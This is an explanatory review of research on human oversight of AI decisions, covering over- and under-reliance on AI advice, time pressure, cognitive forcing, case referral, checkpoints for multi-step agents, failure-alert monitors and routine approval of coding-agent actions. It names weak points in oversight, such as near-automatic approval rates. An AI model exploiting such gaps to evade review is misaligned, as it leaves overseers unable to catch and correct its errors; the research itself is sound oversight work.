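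People searched less because of the AI but then ignored it, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they ignored it mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' statistical model, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, whereas correcting people's distrust of the AI raised it by 0.1. Overconfidence might also help explain the short searches, since a person who feels sure after one quick lookup has no reason to make a second, but the experiment did not test this.

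In the best arrangement they found, the AI decides alone when it is confident and passes the other statements to people together with its probability. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help, and people spent less than half as much time. For the statements passed to people, it made almost no difference whether they saw the AI's probability. When the experimenters reduced the probability to one of three levels, people did not search more, save effort or become less accurate.

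These findings apply to statements for which both kinds of error are equally bad and the AI is calibrated. Firing on a ship because an AI is confident would need much stronger evidence that both conditions hold. The effect on effort may also be larger elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort with a more precise AI and were more accurate overall with a less precise one. One would expect this where the curve is not convex.

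### Radiologists who took slightly longer

Professionals might behave differently from people recruited online. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologist also saw an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the standard for judging the readings.

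The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With its help, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average came no closer to the experts' standard. Reading a case took 5.9 seconds longer with the AI, on an average of 154 seconds. So there was no sign that the AI shortened the search, although radiologists could have spent slightly less time looking at the image, because the total also includes reading the AI's probabilities.

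Giving radiologists the clinical history added about eight seconds and brought their estimates 4% closer to the standard. The AI assessment added nearly the same amount of time but didn't help. It was based only on the X-ray, which the radiologists already had, while the history contained information that the image did not.

The average also hides two opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. When each abnormality is judged separately, the only possible answers are present and absent, so perfect reasoners could not have done worse with the AI than without it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight (0.26, where a perfect reasoner would give 1) and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. When the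 AI was uncertain, they raised their estimates where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

The two experiments found different reasons why people underuse an AI assessment. The online participants were overconfident in their own abilities, while the radiologists distrusted the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but are wary of outside advice, and that the reverse is true of amateurs. The experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

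They also measured different kinds of search. The fact-checkers could look for new evidence, while the radiologists could only look harder at what was already on the screen. The radiologists' answers included a single yes-or-no recommendation for treatment or follow-up, which doesn't show whether they wanted another scan. The radiology experiment therefore leaves open whether a doctor with an AI orders fewer tests, which is the question the treatment example raises.

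### Systems that propose the next test

If an AI assessment can lead people to stop looking for evidence, one remedy is for the system to suggest what to look at next. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a system that does this for sepsis. It uses a patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results to predict the risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours. Some laboratory results are usually missing, so the system also lists the five missing tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. Before ordering a test, a clinician can see how its result might change the prediction.

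The reassuring theorem about two states is unlikely to apply to sepsis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI support for sepsis treatment, describes clinicians choosing among intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and drugs that remove fluid, with guidelines that can't prescribe the best choice for every patient. The clinician therefore has to learn more than whether the patient has sepsis. A risk score that covers only that question could end the search too early, as the AI's assessment of severity did in the treatment example.

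In that example, the doctor would begin to test some of the non-severe patients again if testing became about 7% cheaper. If it became about a fifth cheaper, decision quality would return to the 0.364 that the doctor achieved without the AI. A list of suggested tests saves the clinician the work of deciding which test to order, which is part of the cost of testing, although the price of the test stays the same. Researchers could estimate how large a part it is by running a trial that compares the tests clinicians order with and without the list.

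SepsisLab's way of ranking tests has a weakness, however, because the test that most reduces a prediction's uncertainty isn't always the one most likely to change the decision. If a clinician treats every patient whose risk of sepsis is above 20%, a test that moves a patient's estimated risk from 60% to either 40% or 80% makes the prediction more certain without changing what the clinician does.

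*DECIDE-Lab*, a mathematical framework for choosing laboratory tests, ranks them by value of information instead. Its worked example on sepsis uses representative figures from the medical literature to illustrate the method and isn't meant as a treatment protocol. It also warns that testing shouldn't delay treatment when sepsis is already likely enough. A system that always offers five more tests could lead clinicians to keep testing when they should act, which is the opposite of the doctor's mistake in the treatment example.

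Neither ranking helps much when the system is confidently wrong. If a system puts a patient's risk at 2% when the true figure is 30%, it will calculate that further tests are hardly worth doing, just as the overseer who trusted a mistaken 0.97 saw little point in sending the drone.

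## Time pressure and the moment at which the AI speaks

An overseer who is short of time has to decide on less evidence. Under the stopping rules described earlier, the overseer should accept less certainty as the deadline nears. If an AI assessment is already on the screen, adopting it is usually the quickest way to finish, so time pressure should make people follow AI assessments more often, including the wrong ones. The size of this effect may depend on whether the assessment appears before, during or after the overseer examines the evidence. A system's designer can choose when the assessment appears, even when nobody can give the overseer more time.

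### Alien patients against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied both the time available and the order of events. Participants played doctors treating a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, which participants used to prescribe one of five medicines. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog caused low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also fitted the rules but accounted for fewer symptoms, so they earned half a point instead of a full one.

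An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. One group of participants saw its recommendation together with the puzzle. A second group gave an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. A third group worked without AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these arrangements. The time pressure came from two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, and then showed negative numbers, but participants could take longer than 60 seconds.

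In an experiment with 159 people, each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Those who saw the recommendation first accepted 51% of the wrong or second-best ones without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked a timed shift, they kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, so the untimed shifts were a poor comparison. An overseer who has just handled an emergency may likewise keep deciding quickly afterwards.

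They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute session, either with the clocks throughout or without them:

| When the recommendation appeared | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Bad recommendations accepted, no clocks | Bad recommendations accepted, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
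| With the puzzle | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

This time, working under time pressure clearly made people who saw the recommendation first accept more bad ones, but their scores hardly fell. Four in ten recommendations were bad, so accepting them 18 percentage points more often added only about seven bad answers per 100 puzzles. Half of the bad recommendations also still earned half a point.

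Relying more on the AI was also a reasonable response to the clocks. People working alone scored 0.66 without the clocks, close to the AI's 0.70, but only 0.51 with them, while the AI was as good as before. People in a hurry may also have accepted some bad answers that they would have reached alone, as happened with the wrong advice in Strickland's aircraft experiment.

Asking for a first answer made little difference without the clocks. With them, it led people to accept fewer bad recommendations, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and raised the score by only 0.02, which was not a significant gain. If that gain is real, each additional point took nearly 12 minutes of extra work.

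### Some people accept more than others

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups by how many bad recommendations they accepted. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the clocks. The researchers see this as evidence that over-reliance is a stable trait. Participants who accepted fewer bad recommendations scored higher than both the AI alone and people working alone. With the clocks, those who accepted more did no better than the AI.

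The evidence for a trait covers only 20 minutes of one task, though, and people who settle on a strategy early and stick to it would show the same pattern. In the experiment with alternating shifts, the behavior of people who began without the clocks in their first shift did not predict their behavior in the other three, although this comparison included only 41 people. Personality questionnaires helped little, with at most marginal links to neuroticism and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking).

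A designer could make use of a habit even if it lasts only one session. On hard puzzles with the clocks, people prone to over-reliance scored about 70% when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation and 55% when they saw it first. The others did about as well either way, and were faster when the recommendation came first. A system could therefore observe someone's first few decisions and ask for an initial answer only from those who seem to need it. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the group with mixed arrangements, so it probably rests on a couple of dozen over-reliant people.

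Without time pressure, seeing the recommendation on only some puzzles led people to accept more bad recommendations than seeing it on every puzzle did. This difference disappeared under time pressure.

### Does hurry always make people follow the AI?

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on this, and on whether following the AI more is good. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with a highly reliable aid and plenty of time tended to ignore its recommendation and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendation and did as well as the aid or better.

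In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) report two experiments on luggage screening. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. In a simulation of matching missiles to missions, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when time was short but did not significantly change their strategy.

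Professionals seem to rely on the AI a little more when rushed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each session.

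With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI also misled people. Some genetic tests need tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. In 38 of 560 aided estimates, someone who had been right alone moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. In 29 others, the AI corrected a mistake.

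Of those 38 errors, 19 came with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure didn't make them more common. It may have made them larger, since they were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without. With so few cases, the researchers described this difference without testing it. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. An estimate near 25% can easily cross the threshold from one session to the next, and nobody in the experiment made a second estimate without the AI.

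Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Participants' final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's figure as on their own earlier estimates. Participants relied more on the AI's figure under the countdown, and those with more experience relied on it less.

Time pressure may strengthen whichever answer a person starts from, which would explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. People who begin with a figure or an opinion tend to adjust away from it too little, which psychologists call anchoring, and someone in a hurry may stop adjusting sooner. They would then stick to the AI's answer if they saw it first, or to their own if they had already answered. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues that fits this idea, in which participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. When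 they had less time to revise, they usually followed the AI less. Less time for the first look had no consistent effect.

### Pressure from money and from the clock

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) fits the anchoring account less well. In the study, 302 people judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. Each correct answer earned them 50 cents. For a third of the reviews, a wrong answer also lost them 80 cents. For another third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

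People rushed under the time limit, taking about 20 seconds per review even though they had time to spare. Haduong and Smith attribute this to anxiety. Accuracy fell slightly, and participants were more likely to give up a correct first answer after wrong advice. The harm was clearest when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

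The experimenters chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Deferring to it therefore could not help as it did in the alien-doctor task, where the AI was much better than the hurried participants.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. It raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, so it made sense to try harder. But people are right about such reviews only about 55% of the time, and rereading a text doesn't help much if they can't tell which features matter. An overseer who feels that a decision is important may also take longer over it without deciding any better, unless they use the extra time to get new evidence.

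### When the assessment arrives during the look

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested an AI that answers while the person is already looking. They analysed data from 17 people who wore virtual-reality headsets showing a dim landscape from a flying drone. When an object came into view, a targeting mark appeared over it, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The mark turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not.

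One version of the AI coloured the mark at once and was right 78% of the time. The other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the advice was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the instant AI and 61.1% with the slower one. When the advice was correct, they were right 87.1% and 90.3% of the time, respectively.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the instant colour led people to comply before they had looked properly, while the late colour conflicted with an impression they had already formed. This is plausible, but speed and accuracy varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People would normally trust a more accurate AI more and follow its errors more often, so accuracy alone doesn't obviously explain the result. But some participants may have pressed the button before the late colour appeared, and so had no advice to resist.

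The study has other weaknesses. The paper describes the viewing conditions as constant darkness in one place and as alternating easy and hard blocks in another. If the hard blocks coincided with one of the AIs, lighting could explain part of the gap. The late AI also made only about 15 errors per person.

Better resistance to false advice also didn't mean that people outperformed the AI. Weighting the figures by how often each AI was right gives participants an overall accuracy of about 79% with the instant AI and 87% with the late one. The AIs alone would have scored 78% and 90%, so participants did about one point better than the instant AI and about three points worse than the late one.

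The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. With false advice, teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the instant AI and 100% with the late one. They attribute the difference to shared errors, because a team corrects little if its members all follow the same false cue. But these team members never talked to each other, and all 11.7 million simulated decisions came from the same 17 people. (The study's main purpose was to test whether brain recordings could correct such errors, which they partly did in the simulations.)

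### Giving more time to doubtful cases

If time pressure makes people stick to the AI's answer, more time might make them less likely to do so. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course from facts such as absences and past failures, with an AI's prediction shown. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 test cases, the experimenters reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that participants had a good chance of spotting. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

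On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, although it was wrong on seven of them. So the extra time mainly helped people act on errors they could recognise.

If errors are rare, allowing extra time for every case adds a lot of delay for each additional error caught. Suppose an AI makes a recognisable error in one case out of ten. Allowing 25 seconds instead of 10 for each of 100 cases adds 25 minutes and catches about two more errors. The extra time is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than about 13 minutes of delay.

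Rastogi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 479 people, in which some participants had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Others had about 18 seconds for every case, or a random mix of long and short times, so the average was the same in every group. The researchers proved that giving more time when the AI is unsure is the best allocation if extra time improves decisions in those cases and worsens them when the AI is confident.

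The allocation did not improve overall accuracy. All the groups with an AI were right between 61% and 62% of the time, as were people who worked alone with 25 seconds per case. The gain was limited to cases in which the AI was unsure and wrong. In those cases, people were right 43.8% of the time if they had the extra time and also saw a label showing that the AI's confidence was low. People in the other groups with an AI, including one that had the extra time without the label, were right between 36% and 38% of the time. No group saw the label without the extra time, so most of the gain may have come from the label.

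Extra time also didn't undo the effect of seeing a wrong prediction. People working alone were right on 61.8% of those cases, far more than any group that saw the AI's answer.

The allocation also led people to reject some good advice. People who were given the adjusted times with no explanation for them agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that giving people more time only on low-confidence predictions made the AI seem worse than it was.

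### Making people answer or wait first

Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer until the person has had a chance to think. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt hasty judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of timing an AI's suggestion on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds while a message told them the AI was processing the image, and others saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and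 an explanation immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people in the comparison groups picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. In the forcing groups, the figures were 48% and 27%. People without an AI were right on 49% of these meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all meals, people chose 57% of ingredients correctly with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of correct choices from about 72% to about 67%. On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. With a more accurate AI, the good advice that forcing led people to reject would outweigh the bad advice it helped them resist.

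The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a 30-second wait had no measurable advantage over a button, which adds almost no time. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions, and they tended to do worst when the AI's suggestion was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted most. Those with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing, although it may have been meant for overseers who dislike the extra step and don't enjoy the thinking.

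Later evidence is mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, and three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance and trust.

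Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An alien's prescription is fairly easy to check against the rules. Nobody can check a prediction of violence on the spot, so a pause gives the clinician time to think but little to check. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that requiring a first answer had less effect in their study because the puzzles were new to everyone and demanded careful thought anyway. They also note that experts may pay less attention to the AI's advice after working out an answer themselves, and so miss out on good advice.

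The advantage of a required first answer over a plain waiting period is that it shows where the person and the AI disagree before either has influenced the other. Suppose an overseer is right in 80% of two-way decisions, the AI is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74 of 100 cases and are both wrong in only two of those. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the AI is right 18 times.

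If a first answer takes ten seconds and a full check takes two minutes, answering all 100 cases and checking only the disagreements takes about 69 minutes, compared with 200 for checking everything. If the checks always find the right answer, two errors remain, compared with ten for someone who follows the AI every time. More would remain if the overseer and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, as they may when both read the same image. If the overseer sees the AI's answer first and shifts towards it, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

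## One overseer with many cases or agents

When an overseer has several open cases, the cost of a check includes the time that the other cases wait.

Suppose four contacts appear at once, and each adds a loss of 2 for every minute it stays undecided. The overseer can settle any of them immediately on the AI assessment, or send the drone from the earlier example, which needs a minute per contact and can look at only one at a time:

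| AI assessment | Value of the look | Loss from delay if this is the only check | Extra loss from delay if the overseer also checks the contacts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 12.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 6.75 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 6.25 | 2 | 8 |

Each contact would be worth checking if it were the only one. With all four present, the overseer should check three and hold fire on the fourth straight away, because checking the fourth would gain 6.25 but lose 8 through delay.

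The order of the checks doesn't matter here because all the contacts lose the same amount per minute. If the 0.70 contact were closing in and losing 6 a minute, the overseer should check it first, even though checking the 0.80 contact is worth more. The total loss from delay for the three checks would be 16, compared with 20 if the 0.80 contact went first.

Contacts usually keep arriving, so the wait grows quickly as the overseer gets busier. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly a minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait before a check starts of half a minute when checks fill 50% of the overseer's time, two minutes at 80% and four and a half at 90%. Including the check itself, a contact loses 6 at 80% and 11 at 90%. A check worth 6.25 barely covers the loss at 80%, even without counting the delay it causes to other contacts.

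### Referring the right number of cases

If the time is fixed, the overseer makes more errors when the queue is long, because each case gets less attention. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, designed a rule for this situation. An automated classifier examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a person, whose accuracy falls as the number of referred cases (the task load) rises.

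The rule depends on a referral index for each case, which is the expected loss if the automation decides minus the expected loss if the person decides at a given load. The system calculates it using the automation's probability for the case and the person's hit and false-alarm rates at that load. For each possible load, the system ranks the cases by their index, takes as many from the top as the load allows and adds up their indices. It then refers the set with the largest total to the person. Kaza and colleagues prove that no other choice has a lower expected loss.

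In their experiments, people had two minutes to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using a decision tree. Someone who followed the tree correctly would detect 87% of the hostile objects and raise a false alarm on 4.6% of the others. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple description fitted the results fairly well. In this description, a person needs 12 seconds per object and so finishes ten, and a coin toss settles the rest. With their losses of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, it gives these figures:

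| Automation's probability that the object is hostile | Loss if the automation decides | Loss if the person decides, load of 10 | Loss if the person decides, load of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The doubtful object is worth referring at either load. The object at 0.10 is worth referring only at the lower load, because at 15 the person would do worse with it than the automation would. In this simple description, a load above ten never helps, because each extra referral replaces one of the automation's decisions with a coin toss.

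The first experiment measured how accuracy fell with load over 24 rounds of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects each. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the objects, which left 18 of 28 people. The measured curve therefore describes people who could mostly keep up, and a slower overseer would need a lighter load than the rule assigns.

In the second experiment, 14 other people (after one exclusion) worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under two policies. A "blind" policy always referred seven objects chosen at random. The index policy chose which objects to refer and how many, rarely more than nine per batch, and had a significantly lower total loss. It referred between 70 and 100 objects over the 12 batches, compared with 84 under the blind policy, so the lower loss probably came mostly from choosing better cases.

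Random referral is a weak baseline, though. In simulations, Kaza and colleagues also tested a policy that chose cases by their index but kept the load constant, and it did almost as well as the full rule. An organisation that wants a predictable workload would lose little by fixing the load.

The rule treats the person's accuracy as a known function of load alone. Participants could rest between rounds, so fatigue played little part. The rule also assumes that the person neither sees the automation's evidence nor considers that the automation was unsure about the case. This protects against automation bias, but it loses whatever the automation's evidence could have added.

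### Checking an agent's work along the way

When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, the overseer can check its work after each step, at the end or somewhere in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that most commercial agents ask for confirmation only at the end. They watched eight people supervise agents and repeatedly saw the same sequence. People checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

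Their model finds the checkpoints that minimise the total time this takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes the same time, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(steps i + 1 to j are all correct) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T*(m − 1)]

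The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and T* is the shortest expected time from a verified step onwards. The first term is the time to confirm, and the second covers the case where every step is correct. The bracket covers an error at step m. In that case the user inspects each step up to m, explains the mistake, waits while the agent redoes steps m to j, and carries on from step m − 1, the last one known to be correct. The model works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, and chooses the best next checkpoint from each position. It leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under any schedule.

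For an online shopping task, Zhou and colleagues used eight steps, each 87.5% likely to be right, and 20 seconds to redo a step. In one of their simulations, confirming takes ten seconds and inspecting a step takes three. With these values, a single check at the end finds an error about two times out of three. Leaving out t_correct, which is the same for every schedule, the formula gives an expected time of 136 seconds for one check at the end, 118 for a check after every step, and 89 for a check about every two steps.

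Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules on 48 people, each of whom supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

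Every trial in this comparison contained an error, but the model's own accuracy figures imply that about one run in three would contain none. Intermediate checks only add time to an error-free run, so the average saving in use would probably be smaller. The saving also shrinks as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each step was right 99% of the time.

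The model minimises the time until one task is finished, including the time the agent spends working. In the study, confirming and diagnosing took only 22% of the total, and the agent's work took the rest. Someone with five agents could attend to the other four while each one works, so time lost to redoing steps would matter less and interruptions would matter more. The best schedule would probably have fewer checks, unless the tasks were urgent.

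The model also assumes that a user who checks always finds an error if there is one. In five of the 40 trials with the first eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error. In three of those trials, they noticed that something had gone wrong in the cooking game but expected the agent to fix it later.

### Agents that decide when to ask

In the designs so far, the system chooses what the person reviews. An agent can also lack information it needs, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, and either look for it or ask the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search its records, do the parts of its task that don't need the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question at any time and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The person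 is available in a share *a* of the periods and answers at most one question in each.

An agent that searches without success should grow less hopeful, because the information may not be in the records at all. If p is the probability that it is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if so, the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

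With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 0.30 on the first search to 0.21, 0.14, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do needs two thresholds on the number of failed searches. The first tells it when to ask. The second tells it when to stop searching while its question waits for an answer. It should search again as long as:

q(k) × (η + w / a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's answer, and w the loss for each period the task stays unfinished. A successful search avoids the need for the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, an agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failed searches.

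When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for an interruption. In the same example, the agent asks at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. If the penalty is 60, the agent searches six times before asking, one more than it would if it had already asked, because it avoids the interruption only if a search succeeds before it asks.

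Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. A purchasing agent that still has to compute delivery costs can ask the manager about the date and compute while it waits, whereas a search would take time from the computing. In one of their examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when the agent has one more unit of such work. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge how well it uses its overseer's attention.

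When several agents need answers, the best order depends on the whole queue. In another of their examples, task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its agent can find the information itself. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task, whose agent can't find the information itself, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for the third task.

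Scoring each task separately therefore cannot always produce the best order. Wang and colleagues instead estimate, for every pair of tasks, the extra loss from the delay caused by sharing one overseer. If neither agent can find its answer itself and neither has other work, this extra loss is the smaller of the two losses per period, divided by a. For example, if two contacts each lose 2 a minute and the overseer is always available (a = 1), the extra loss is 2, because the second contact waits one more minute.

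In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It beat always asking by 18%, and searching once and then asking by 29%. But it beat a policy that ignored the other agents by only 1.1% on average, so for small groups most of the gain comes from deciding well for each agent by itself. Its advantage over that policy grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

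Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents on purchasing decisions. When searching was expensive, their policy saved 11% over the policy that ignores the other agents if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available, because both policies then asked every question immediately. A script played the person and always answered correctly. The paper's model also assumes correct answers, even at the end of a long queue. If hurried answers are sometimes wrong, an agent that asks sooner will build on wrong answers more often.

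### Alerts before a run has failed

An overseer who can't follow every agent needs to know which one is going wrong. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained a small monitor that estimates, after each turn of a conversation or agent run, how likely it is to end in failure. A second component decides whether to raise an alert or wait for another turn. This is the stopping problem from the single-case theory, with the agent's run as the evidence.

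The stopping component maximises accuracy minus delay, with a weight α on accuracy and 1 − α on delay. (This α is unrelated to the one in the search formula.) Looking one turn ahead, waiting is worthwhile if the next turn raises the chance of a correct prediction by more than (1 − α) / (α × T), where T is the maximum number of turns in the run. If T is 20, this threshold is 5 percentage points with equal weights and 1.25 percentage points when α is 0.8.

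Baidya and colleagues prove that putting more weight on delay never makes the best policy stop later. The added weight lowers the value of continuing but doesn't change the value of stopping. Stopping therefore remains best in every situation where it already was, and may become best in others. On any given run, the policy stops at the same turn or earlier.

The theorem applies to an ideal policy, which the trained policy approximates. In tests, the trained policy mostly behaved as the theorem predicts, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.998 between α and the time of the alert across five sets of runs. An organisation can therefore ask for earlier or later alerts by changing α, without retraining the monitor.

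Early alerts may have to rely on weaker signs, because strong evidence of failure often comes late in a run. Three language models read failed runs in full and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. They rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through.

The monitor's best accuracy at any setting ranged from 78% on persuasion dialogues to 94% on a simulated household task. It had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and earliness on all five sets, scoring 3% to 42% better than the other trained stopping methods on the researchers' measure. A monitor that prompted a large language model for a probability at every turn was more accurate on the household task (97%) but had a worse trade-off. It also cost at least 1,100 times as much per decision and took about three seconds or more, compared with 0.03 to 0.11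 seconds for the small monitor. When dozens of agents are running, these differences in cost and speed determine whether every turn is checked.

Baidya and colleagues measure whether an alert is right and how early it comes, but note that they don't measure how well the intervention works. Their objective treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which may not suit a busy overseer. Suppose 20 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor correctly judges 80% of the failing runs and 80% of the others. The overseer gets 16 true alerts and 16 false ones, so half of the investigations find nothing, and each of those delays the rest.

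### When approvals become routine

As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gain experience, they move only partly from approving its actions to interrupting it. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by the company. The share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but people who found the agent unhelpful had probably stopped using it by then, which would also raise the share who let it run.

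When the agent does ask for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Like a compliance rate, an approval rate doesn't show whether people reviewed the request before agreeing to it.

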